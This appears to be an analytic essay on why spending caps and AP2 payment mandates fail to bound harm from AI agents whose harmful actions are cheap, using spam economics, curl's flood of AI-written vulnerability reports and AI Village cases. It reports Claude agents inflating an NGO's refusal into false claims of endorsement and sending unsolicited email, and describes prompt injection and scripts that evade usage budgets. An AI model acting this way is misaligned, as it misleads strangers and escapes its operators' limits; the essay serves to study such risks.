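# Harmful AI agent activity that spending caps do not catch

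## What do spending caps and payment mandates on AI agents control?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions through tools (a browser, an email account, code, a means of payment) over many steps and with little supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Companies have begun to let agents buy things and to limit how much they can spend. A purchase cap limits what an agent may pay sellers, per transaction or per period. A usage budget limits what it may spend on its own running, mainly fees for the language model and computing. "Spending cap" covers both. A payment mandate is more detailed than a cap. It is a signed statement that software can check, setting out what an agent may buy and on what conditions.

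Runaway behaviour is agent activity that continues or grows beyond what the operator wanted, whether or not anyone meant harm. These controls guard against one form of it. When the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) opened its services to agents in April, it described the fear, in a customer's words, that the agent "goes a bit overboard and starts buying dozens of domains". Stripe, the payments company that designed the scheme with Cloudflare, therefore sets a default limit of $100 a month on what an agent can spend with any one provider.

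People hope such limits will restrain agents as a budget restrains a shopper. A shopper with a fixed budget buys less as the bill grows and stops when the money runs out, so a burst of buying dies down without anyone stepping in. Damping is anything that makes a burst of activity shrink instead of grow, and monetary damping does this through cost. It could work on an agent in two ways, because the agent might weigh the price of each step or might run out of money. A cap guarantees only that the money runs out. An agent that gives no weight to cost will go at full speed up to the limit and then halt. The cap is still valuable because it works whatever went wrong inside the agent. If a domain costs $10 and the limit is $100, the eleventh purchase fails.

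### One purchase under AP2

Payment mandates are newer than spending caps. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, on 16 September 2025. It released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, and at the same time gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The new version added purchases that an agent completes while the user is away, such as buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that a person used to approve each transaction, whereas an agent can decide if, when and how to pay from instructions it received earlier.

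AP2 is meant to close that gap without trusting the agent. The AP2 documentation treats prompt injection (text planted in a web page or message that an agent follows as if its user had written it) as infeasible to prevent. It therefore classes every language model in the chain as a potential attacker and requires ordinary deterministic code to do all the checking.

AP2 has two types of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), which supplies the payment details, to the card network if there is one, and to the merchant's payment processor. Each type comes in an open form, which lists conditions, and a closed form, which authorises one particular purchase.

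The documentation includes sample data for one purchase of a limited-edition gold sneaker, priced at $199 with a limit of $200. When the user is absent, the purchase proceeds as follows.

1. The user tells the shopping agent what to buy, and the agent drafts the two open mandates. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen with no language model behind it, shows them to the user, confirms the user's identity (by fingerprint, say) and signs them with the user's key. The open Checkout Mandate in the sample allows one pair of one named shoe from one named merchant. The open Payment Mandate allows up to $200 to the same merchant. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can make use of them, and both expire after an hour. The user leaves.
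2. The agent fills a cart and goes to checkout. The merchant returns a signed statement of the cart and its price, and requires a mandate before going any further.
3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key. Both include a hash of the merchant's statement (a short fingerprint computed from the data), so neither will work for a different cart.
4. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks that $199 falls within the permitted range and that the payee is on the list, and only then releases a payment token.
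5. The merchant receives the token with the open and closed Checkout Mandates. It compares the closed mandate with the cart as it now stands, compares the cart with the user's conditions, and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token and the Payment Mandates belong to this checkout. It then returns a signed Payment Receipt to the agent, the credential provider and the network, and the merchant returns a signed Checkout Receipt to the agent.

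In the sample, the agent signs the closed Payment Mandate 13 seconds after the user signs the open ones, and the closed Checkout Mandate six seconds after that. If the price had been $201, the credential provider would have returned an error receipt and released nothing. The merchant would have rejected the purchase if the agent had picked a different shoe. A merchant or credential provider that cannot tell whether the conditions are met can also ask the user to approve the purchase personally.

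A user can also sign conditions for a series of purchases. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits that include a range for each amount, a list of payees, a window of dates, a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. If the budget is *B* and the agent has already made payments *p*₁ to *p*ₙ under the mandate, a further payment *q* goes through only if *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ + *q* ≤ *B*. The maximum number of payments applies regardless of their amounts, so it is the closest thing in AP2 to a quota on actions, but it covers only payments.

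AP2 forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for two checkouts at once, but signatures alone cannot enforce this rule. The duty falls first on the shopping agent, which must not sign a second closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 assigns that duty to the agent's non-deterministic portion, the part that runs on a language model. It mentions using deterministic code to check each closed mandate before signing, but only as one way to carry out the duty. Credential providers, networks and processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. Protection against double spending therefore depends on the agent itself, unless one of these other parties tracks which mandates have been used.

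Many guides still describe an earlier design with three mandates. In the version that Google launched in 2025, an Intent Mandate contained the conditions for a purchase made while the user was absent, a Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of an exact cart, and a Payment Mandate signaled to the card network and the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. A PayPal developer guide describes all three, and Davis Wright Tremaine's legal guide *The Next AI Frontier* relies on the Intent and Cart Mandates. Roughly, the open mandates of version 0.2 replace the Intent Mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the Cart Mandate. The Payment Mandate kept its name but gained the limits on amount, payee and budget.

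### Every check waits for a checkout

All the safeguards in the sneaker purchase take effect at checkout. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to have a Checkout Mandate before completing a checkout, the credential provider to have a Payment Mandate before returning a payment credential, and the processor to have that credential before processing the transaction. The companion standard for online shops, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), also requires a mandate at this point. Once both sides have declared support for mandates, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) bars the business from accepting a request to complete a checkout if the request lacks one.

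No comparable check happens before a purchase or outside one. AP2 is a security feature inside a commerce protocol, and its scope excludes even the rules for browsing a catalogue. An agent could load a shop's product pages ten thousand times without presenting a mandate, as long as it never tried to buy anything. An agent also needs no mandate to fetch a public web page or send an email, though the mail server may require a password. No merchant, credential provider or payment processor takes part in either action, so nobody is there to check a mandate.

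AP2's designers say that their authorisation model, in which a user signs a mandate and a verifier demands to see it before letting an action proceed, could apply more generally in future. That would need a verifier with both the power and a reason to refuse. A merchant can refuse a sale, and checking the mandate protects its own money. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that when a cardholder disputes a charge as unauthorised, the loss can pass back through the card system to the merchant, unless the merchant can produce enough evidence of authorisation. It is much less obvious who would have the power and a reason to check a mandate before an agent sends an email.

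The computer scientist Aashis Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a case where mandates and caps give different results. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. A $30 purchase cap would allow the order because the price is within the limit. A merchant that required a mandate would reject it because the user never signed one. Luitel concludes that someone has to check the rule "where the money moves". This seems right for purchases, but the method can't cover actions that move no money, because they involve no payment at which to check the rule.

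### What card limits and usage budgets count

Card companies are building similar controls. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026. A business issues credentials to its agents and defines which purchases they may make and how much they may spend, and those limits are enforced at the point of payment, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. American Express has published a framework in which the customer approves a merchant, a maximum budget and other conditions in advance. Those conditions set the scope of the credential that the agent uses in place of the card number, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is working on a common way for merchants, issuers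 and networks to learn what a consumer authorised. The spending limit in each scheme counts money being paid to a seller, whatever other conditions the scheme adds.

A cap's effect depends on whether it applies to each provider or to total spending. Stripe's default cap of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so an agent that signs up with ten providers could spend $1,000 a month without breaching it. Users can close that gap with the commands in Stripe's *projects billing*, which set a monthly limit across all providers as well as separate limits for each. According to the same page, Stripe requires a payment method before an agent can take out a paid plan. That requirement doesn't cover free plans, which also add nothing to the spending total.

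Usage budgets count the cost of requests to language models. Cloudflare offers one in its AI Gateway, a service that passes a program's requests on to the companies that run the models. The gateway calculates each request's cost from the model's price and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), then adds it to a running total. Once the total is over the limit, the gateway blocks further requests. It records a cost only after the request has finished, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly push the total past the limit.

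A usage budget reaches further than a purchase cap because an agent that buys nothing still needs its model for the next step. Even an agent that only writes emails will eventually exhaust the budget and stop. But the gateway adds up the cost of text, and a threat costs no more to write than a thank-you note of the same length. A model can also use one request to write a short script that fetches pages for hours without another entry at the gateway. A usage budget limits everything an agent does through its model, but whether the limit is low enough to matter depends on how much damage the agent can do before reaching it.

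### What the caps do well

Spending caps and payment mandates limit the harm an agent can do through purchases. A cap on each transaction stops a single absurdly expensive order. A budget or a maximum number of payments stops an agent that keeps buying the same thing because it missed a confirmation. Tying a Payment Mandate to one cart prevents a thief who copies it from using it for another, and limiting the payment token to one checkout prevents a hijacked agent from draining a wallet at one shop after another. Caps also restrain any harmful scheme that requires purchases, such as a fraud that depends on hundreds of new domains. According to AP2's documentation, the checks keep the worst-case impacts "strictly bounded" even if an attacker steers the agent to a bad product.

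That is a claim about a design, and there is little experience with it so far. The live consumer transaction in The Paypers' report on Mastercard was a coffee purchase, and the test of Agent Pay for Machines was a single pilot in Singapore. The limits also don't settle every dispute over money. Luitel points out that AP2 can show what the user approved but does not determine who bears the loss when something goes wrong. US law typically limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised charges to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but it is still unclear how a merchant can prove authorisation when an agent made the purchase. The logic of the design is still sound, because if every payment must go through a party that keeps a running total and can refuse payments, the total will not go far past the limit.

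However, "impacts" there means the impacts of a purchase. An agent that pesters strangers, copies a website or opens hundreds of free accounts could end the month with nothing counted against its purchase cap and much of its usage budget unspent. This leaves open which kinds of harmful behaviour these checks never cover, and how much damage that behaviour can do.

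## When does a limit on spending also limit harm?

A spending cap limits harm only to the extent that doing harm costs money. An action's visible cost is the amount it takes from the capped account, and its harm per dollar is the damage it does to others divided by that cost. The higher the harm per dollar, the more damage an agent can do under a $20 cap.

### The bound

Suppose an agent can take *k* kinds of action. It takes action *i* a number of times *n*ᵢ, each time at visible cost *c*ᵢ and each time doing harm *h*ᵢ. The cap is *B*, so

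*n*₁*c*₁ + … + *n*ₖ*c*ₖ ≤ *B*.

Total harm is *n*₁*h*₁ + … + *n*ₖ*h*ₖ. If every cost is above zero, each term *n*ᵢ*h*ᵢ equals the money spent on that action, *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, multiplied by its harm per dollar, *h*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ. Now replace all these ratios with the largest of them, *r*. The total can only rise, and it becomes *r* times total spending, which is at most *B*. Therefore

total harm ≤ *r* × *B*, where *r* is the largest *h*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ.

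An agent can reach this bound, less a few leftover cents, by spending its whole limit on the action that does the most harm per dollar. So the operator can't safely assume a lower figure without knowing more about what the agent will do.

A spending cap is a useful limit on harm when *r*, the harm done per dollar of visible cost, is small, as it is for unwanted purchases. An agent that buys a needless $10 domain costs its operator about $10. If we count that loss as harm, *r* is about 1, and a $100 cap keeps the loss to about $100. With *r* at 1,000, the same cap permits $100,000 of damage. If a harmful action has no visible cost, the cap does not limit the harm at all, because the agent can repeat the action indefinitely without using up any of the cap.

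The derivation assumes that every repetition does the same amount of harm. The bound still holds if later repetitions do less harm, but it can fail if they do more. For example, a few unwanted emails are a nuisance, but ten thousand can make an inbox unusable. In that case, *h*ᵢ must be the highest average harm per repetition that the agent could cause within the limit.

One practical difficulty is that the operator chooses the cap *B* to suit the useful work, while *r* depends on the worst thing the agent could do with its tools. An agent with $20 of useful work needs a cap of at least $20. The relevant *B* also grows with the number of agents, since fifty agents with $20 each have $1,000 between them.

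### How a harmful action comes to cost so little

A spending cap, however low, does not limit harmful actions that are free. Econlib's *Consuming Spam Mail*, an essay from the days of slow, metered mobile connections, explains that email carries no postage. Internet providers customarily charged a flat rate for a server that could send it, while some recipients paid for each message or for the disk space it used. Once the operator has paid the flat fee, each further message has no visible cost.

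Other actions do create a bill, but someone else pays it. A website's owner pays for the computing that answers a scraper (a program that copies pages in bulk). Spammers have long sent mail through botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose owners pay for the electricity and the connection. Companies also give service away to attract customers. According to *Amazon SES pricing*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers new customers up to $200 in credits, which they can spend on its bulk email service among other things. At the basic rate of 10 cents per thousand emails, $200 would pay for two million before the operator owed anything, if AWS let a new account send that many. In all these cases the operator sees no cost, as with free email, but the remedy might differ. Someone could in principle redirect an existing bill to the operator, but where nobody charges, someone would first have to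 set a price.

The charge can also be real but so small relative to the harm that the resulting limit on harm is too loose to protect anyone. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign blog, reports that email advertising can break even with a response rate of 0.0001%, or one reply in a million, while paper junk mail needs roughly 2%, or one in fifty. Senders of paper junk mail therefore have a financial reason to leave out people who are unlikely to reply, but senders of email have almost none.

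Spending caps also differ in which costs they count. A purchase cap counts a mailing company's bill but not the model's fee for writing the email, while a usage budget for the model counts only that fee. The following example therefore uses one limit on all spending, which is stricter than a limit of the same size on purchases or model usage alone.

### What $20 buys

An agent that sends unwanted messages under a $20 spending limit could have the model write a personal message to each recipient. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the model reads 1,000 tokens about each recipient and writes a 300-token email (roughly 225 words), the input costs 0.2 cents and the output 0.3 cents. Each message therefore costs half a cent, and $20 pays for 4,000 messages.

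Alternatively, the model could write one email and have a bulk mailing service send it to everyone on a list. AWS charges $0.10 per thousand emails with à la carte pricing, so $20 would pay for emails to 200,000 people. New accounts start on a plan that charges $0.16 per thousand, so $20 would pay for 125,000, but they can switch to à la carte pricing at any time.

If each recipient loses ten seconds, valued at $30 an hour, the loss is 8.3 cents per person. That rate is somewhat below average US pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put average hourly earnings in the private sector at $36.86 in November 2025. At 8.3 cents each, the 4,000 personal messages do about $333 of harm, or 17 times the spending, and the bulk mailing does about $16,700, or 833 times the spending. The same calculation works for other prices on the two lists.

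| Method | Cost per message | Messages for $20 | Value of time lost | Harm per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.75 cents | 533 | $44 | 2.2 |
| Personal, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 cent | 2,000 | $167 | 8.3 |
| Personal, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 cents | 4,000 | $333 | 17 |
| Personal, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 cents | 8,000 | $667 | 33 |
| Fixed text, AWS plan for new accounts | 0.016 cents | 125,000 | $10,400 | 521 |
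| Fixed text, AWS à la carte | 0.01 cents | 200,000 | $16,700 | 833 |

A cap set in dollars allows more activity as models get cheaper. An operator who switches from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5 and keeps the same cap allows 3.75 times as many messages without having decided to.

These are list prices for bare messages, and real costs would differ somewhat. Delivering 4,000 personal messages through AWS would add 40 cents. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to each request, or 1.3 cents at the Sonnet price. An agent that sent mail by clicking through a webmail page would need several requests per message. But Anthropic halves its prices for batches of work that can wait, and charges much less for repeated input that it has stored.

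Ten seconds is a guess. The harm would equal the spending if the interruption lasted 0.6 seconds for a personal message from Sonnet 5.5, or about a hundredth of a second for the bulk email. The result for personal messages therefore depends heavily on the guess. At one second per recipient, their harm would be less than twice the spending, while the bulk mailing would still do 83 times as much harm as it cost. None of these figures includes the harm of a message that frightens or defrauds someone, which could be far greater than a few seconds of lost time.

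In principle, an operator can limit harm at any finite ratio of harm to spending by setting a low enough cap. Keeping the harm from bulk email under $100 would require a cap of 12 cents. That would pay for 24 personal messages from Sonnet 5.5, and few agents could do a useful month's work on that budget.

### The measured case of email spam

The time that recipients lose is an externality, a loss that falls on people who had no part in the decision. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised collected about $200 million a year in gross revenue worldwide. Rao and Reiley call the ratio between the two figures, around 100 to 1, the externality ratio.

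The revenue figure comes from the work of computer scientists who infiltrated and monitored spammers' operations. The cost consists of about $6.5 billion for anti-spam technology, including maintenance staff and extra servers, and almost $14 billion for users' time. Stop Junk Mail reconstructed the figure for users' time.

1. Spammers send 90 billion emails a day, and 1.2% of them get past the filters. That makes 1.08 billion a day, or about 394 billion a year.
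2. Each one takes five seconds to delete, for a total of 547.5 million hours a year.
3. At $25 an hour, the time is worth about $13.7 billion.

Rao told Wood (2012), in *The surprising economics of spam*, that legitimate messages misplaced by filters are a further cost. Stop Junk Mail's sum comes close to the published total without counting these messages, so the estimate may leave that cost out.

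Almost every number in this calculation is open to dispute. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), asked people he knew and concluded that dealing with a spam email takes about one second, which would reduce the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion. He also points out that much of the $6.5 billion businesses pay is income for security firms. It is also unclear whether the total is American or worldwide. Rao and Reiley's abstract describes the cost as American, but a passage of their article quoted in Hern's *The economics of spam* (2012) gives $20 billion as the worldwide total. A wage of $25 an hour is too high for a worldwide total, and the count of 90 billion emails is too high for an American one because, as Stop Junk Mail objects, not all of them went to Americans. The figure for users' time is therefore probably too high either way.

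Sources also differ on the revenue, which Digitopoly and Hern both put at about $300 million instead of $200 million. With that higher revenue and Gans's one second, the ratio is still about 31. Even if users' time is valued at zero, the spending on technology is more than 20 times the revenue. So 100 is a rough figure, but the ratio stays in the tens under all these corrections unless the technology estimate is also badly wrong. For comparison, Hern reports the article's figures for car theft, which costs society around $10 billion and brings thieves around $1 billion, a ratio of 10.

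Stop Junk Mail calculates that the average American internet user would get 4.4 spam emails a day and lose 22 seconds, worth 15 cents, but considers it absurd to assume that people would otherwise have spent those seconds productively. It is right that no employer loses 15 cents of output this way, but people value their free time too, and small losses add up when there are enough victims. Stating the bound in hours avoids pricing those seconds. In the $20 example, the bulk mailing takes 556 hours of other people's time, or 28 hours for every dollar spent.

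The externality ratio also differs slightly from the harm per dollar in the bound, because Rao and Reiley divide by what spammers and merchants receive, whereas a spending cap limits what an operator pays out. A profitable business spends less than it receives, so the harm per dollar spent was probably higher than their ratio. Many retellings of the study give the figure as $100 lost for every $1 of profit. The abstract of a May 2012 draft of *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) used that wording, but the published article uses revenue, which is measured before subtracting the spammers' costs.

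The estimate is fourteen years old and describes people who ran spam businesses, so its ratio does not carry over directly to AI agents. But its filtering figure suggests a correction to the $20 example. If only 1.2% of the bulk mailing reached an inbox, 2,400 people would see it and the harm would fall to $200, or ten times the spending. Mail from a reputable service may get through more often than mail from a botnet, so the harm is probably between 10 and 833 times the spending.

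The harm a spam email does depends on defences that other people pay for. Rao and Reiley, quoted by Digitopoly, reckon that without anti-spam technology users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They add that this isn't a literal forecast, because people would probably stop using email first.

### Does a usage budget cover everything?

A good objection to this is that a usage budget should limit all the harm an agent can do, because every action costs money in model usage, even when the agent buys nothing.

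The objection is correct that a spending cap limits the number of requests. If each request uses at least *c* of a budget *B*, the agent can make at most *B*/*c* requests. This limits harm when each harmful act needs new text from the model and does little damage. For example, a budget of 50,000 tokens would cover 38 of the personal messages described above, at 1,300 tokens each.

But the budget does not limit what one request can do. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard format for specifying agents. Its sample agent reviews changes to software, with a budget of 50,000 tokens and a maximum of ten steps. Even if all 50,000 were output tokens, they would cost only 50 cents at the Sonnet 5.5 price. The agent is fairly harmless because a separate line in the specification allows it only to read a proposed change and post a review comment on the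 code-sharing site GitHub. If the operator also gave it a tool for emailing all of a company's customers, it could email every one of them in a single step, and the model's bill would be the same for ten customers as for a million.

The same framework shows why tokens are a poor measure of harm. Cao and colleagues distinguish external actions, such as sending messages and changing databases, from internal reasoning, which uses tokens and time but leaves the outside world unchanged. Most of a careful agent's spending could therefore go on reasoning that harms nobody. Sending a message adds only the few tokens needed to call a tool, however much harm the message does. They also allow for a penalty on excessive token use in the score that the agent tries to maximise. That would give the agent a reason to think less, but not necessarily to send fewer messages, and it might skip a check that would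 have stopped a bad one.

A spending cap limits harm even less when an agent uses scripts. According to Anthropic, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. If an agent has Sonnet 5.5 read every page it fetches, each page costs half a cent in input, so $20 covers at most 4,000 pages. If the agent instead writes a 2,000-token script to fetch and store the pages, the script costs two cents to write, and running it adds no charge to the model's usage budget, however long it runs.

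The operator could address this by counting computing time as well, which would make the script's cost visible, but that cost would be very low. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month for running code that a model has written, then charges 5 cents an hour. If a machine with internet access cost the same, $20 would pay for 400 hours. A script that fetched one page a second would collect 1.44 million pages in that time, 360 times as many as the model could read for the same money. If the script runs on a free account or a hijacked computer, its running costs don't appear in the operator's budget.

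### A limit that the agent never reaches

Monetary damping is supposed to limit the worst-case harm and also to slow a burst before it reaches the cap. Economists measure the pressure a limit creates with a shadow price, the additional value someone could gain if the limit were one dollar higher.

Suppose the agent's task is to send the fixed text to a list of 200,000 addresses, and its limit is $100. The job costs $20. Raising the limit to $1,000 would change nothing, and neither would lowering it to $50. An additional dollar is worth nothing to the agent, so the shadow price is zero and the limit has no effect on what it does. In the standard theory of choice under a constraint, if *S* is total spending and *λ* is the shadow price, then

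*λ* × (*B* − *S*) = 0.

If any money is left over, *B* − *S* is above zero, so *λ* must be zero. For an agent that makes the best use of its budget, the limit adds *λc*ᵢ to the effective cost of action *i*. When the agent will finish below the limit, that addition is zero for every action. The cap would stop a much larger burst of activity, but it doesn't slow one that stays within the budget.

A tight limit discourages actions in proportion to their visible cost, so for a free action the pressure, *λc*ᵢ, is zero however tight the limit is. A tight limit can also push an agent from expensive actions to cheaper ones that do more harm per dollar. Suppose an operator tells an agent to contact as many people as possible, then cuts its limit from $20 to $5. The agent can now send only 1,000 personal messages written with Sonnet 5.5, down from 4,000, but it can reach 50,000 people if it switches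 to the fixed text. Language models don't reliably optimise in this way, but an agent that was good at saving money would have a reason to switch.

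## How many unwanted messages can an agent send for almost nothing?

In the $20 example, the operator wanted to reach as many strangers as possible. AI agents have also sent bulk email that their operators had not asked for. The best record comes from AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Sage gives a group of agents computers, a shared chat and an open-ended goal, and publishes their activity online. Each agent has a Google Workspace account, so it can write to anyone from an ordinary Gmail page.

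### The AI Village emails

In October 2025 the agents' goal was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents began emailing NGOs to promote it. The next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which they promoted to games journalists and podcast hosts. According to the project's timeline on AI Digest, the agents emailed more than 50 NGOs in the first campaign and sent more than 120 emails in the second. A language model wrote the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

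AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5) tried to send roughly 300 emails. The post originally said that they had sent the emails. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

Most of the emails contained false statements. Heifer International, the only NGO that answered, turned the tool down in separate replies to two agents. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim became more exaggerated over dozens of emails, until Opus 4.1 was telling strangers that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although its own notes recorded the refusal. The emails about the game mostly started out accurate and became less so after five to ten messages.

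Among the other models in the same experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each, and o3 sent none. All the models could send email for free, so price can't explain the difference.

On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 was running as an agent with the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed from the public logs how it emailed thanks to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It took four sessions to write the email, send it and check that the number of messages in its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59, and the log entries span six minutes. Within the previous half hour it had sent similar emails to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, two other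 well-known language designers, and it was already choosing a fourth recipient.

Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. After his complaint and Willison's article spread, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, said that the team had changed the agents' prompt to rule out unsolicited email, and that they probably should have done so during the poverty campaign. Willison at first thought disabling the email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could register for webmail somewhere else.

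No email involved a payment, so only the agents' model use could have counted against a spending cap. At the 1.3 cents per browser request calculated earlier for Sonnet 5.5, seven steps in Gmail cost about 9 cents, which is more than the 8.3 cents that ten seconds of someone's time was worth in the $20 example. By that measure, the email to Pike may well have cost Sage more than Pike's lost time was worth, and Binksmith also thought that the emails wasted very little time. Pike's complaint, though, wasn't about the lost time. Sage was paying for the agents to run for hours every day, and a cap high enough to allow that could not have blocked the thank-you notes specifically.

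### Volunteers' queues

A recipient can delete a thank-you note in seconds, but messages to open-source projects, whose code is public, take much longer to deal with. Anyone can send these projects pull requests (proposed code changes) and reports of security vulnerabilities, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, must work out whether each one is right.

The fullest figures come from curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes them regularly. From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, which paid for reports of real vulnerabilities. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. More than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted problems that language models had made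 up. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive. Stenberg decided against charging reporters a fee, partly because it would deter some people with genuine findings.

Google also paused an open-source bounty because of automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to an ITPro report linked in the site's article *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

An agent can take up many hours of maintainers' time with made-up vulnerability reports for very little money. If a model writes 3,000 tokens without examining any code, the text costs 3 cents at the Sonnet 5.5 price, so $20 pays for about 667 reports. According to Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), processing a report takes hours to days. Even at one hour each, 667 reports would take about seventeen 40-hour weeks. At $30 an hour, as in the earlier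 example, that time is worth about 1,000 times the $20 spent. If maintainers could dismiss each report in ten minutes, their time would still be worth about 167 times the spending.

The invented reports had practically disappeared by spring, but the volume kept rising.

| Period | Reports received by curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |
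| First week of August | 7 | 1 |
| Several days in mid-October | About 10 a day | Not given |
| 5 November, in a single email | 45 | 5 |
| Week to 21 November | 8 | 0 |

The figures come from Stenberg's blog and weekly letters, except for the average intervals between reports, which come from *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg lists more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, whose developers told him they saw the same trend. He calls his poll unscientific.

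According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better tools, rather than the end of the bounty, for the better reports, and points out that many other projects saw the same change. The bounty doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports either. HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, and found that their volume stayed flat or fell slightly. Ending the bounty did not reduce the number of reports curl received.

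### Accurate reports can still overwhelm people

Better reports still burden curl's maintainers, though Stenberg agrees that users benefit when someone finds a real flaw. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he says that curl can't disregard real vulnerabilities just because a model found them, as that would leave its users exposed. This makes it hard for maintainers to limit the number of reports they must handle. In a May post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever before and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. By October, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) described all the key maintainers as overloaded. Ten reports a day at two hours each would take 20 hours of skilled work.

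Many of the flaws are also trivial. Stenberg describes models that combine curl's options in sequences nobody is likely to use and then report whatever goes wrong as a vulnerability. The 45 reports in November came from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, which curl had chosen to join. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) classed 36 of them as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. One was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. He filed the reports over several days to soften the effect on his team, and may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

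High volume does less harm when the person who starts the agent also does the reviewing. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is an account by a maintainer of Perl software who used an agent to work through 20 of his code repositories. He reviewed and merged 575 pull requests, about 27 a day, which is nearly three times curl's daily rate during its busy spell in October. He also caught security holes and old bugs that nobody had fixed in years. Because he did the reviewing himself, the agent put little burden on other people, and he could stop it when he got tired.

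Curl's maintainers could not stop other people's agents from sending vulnerability reports, so they accepted no reports from 1 July until 3 August, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The team feared a surge on reopening, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 8 August 2026. At the spring rate, about thirty would have built up if everyone had waited. Some reporters may have given up, or several may have found the same flaws. Either way, the closure seems to have prevented a good part of the work, not just delayed it. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

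The relief was temporary. In October curl made low- and medium-severity reports public so that more people could help with them. It also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. Help seems to be arriving. By 21 November, Stenberg wrote in that day's letter, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and many of the newcomers use AI tools themselves.

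### People with models and agents on their own

Stenberg wrote in October that all of the hundreds of recent reports to curl involved AI to some extent, but people may have prompted the agents or sent the reports themselves. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he told an audience that the underlying problem is humans, who can easily submit reports with AI. He also suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes their agents wrote. A person who pastes text from a chatbot may have no agent account to cap, and on a flat-rate subscription one more report costs nothing.

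A maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools for language models, tried to measure how many of the project's pull requests came from agents. He added a line to the contributor instructions promising faster approval to automated agents that put three robot emojis in the title. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis, according to a Korean summary by AI Paper Delta. The maintainer suspected that about eight of the others also came from agents, which would bring the share to roughly 70%. The title of another summary, *Open Source Maintainer Finds 40% of Pull Requests Are AI-Generated Bots*, gives a lower figure.

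The mark shows that a model read the instructions and wrote the title, but a person may still have told it to contribute to that project. The list also probably attracts more agents than most projects, and the maintainer acknowledges in a post published by Glama (2026) that the problem is more pronounced there.

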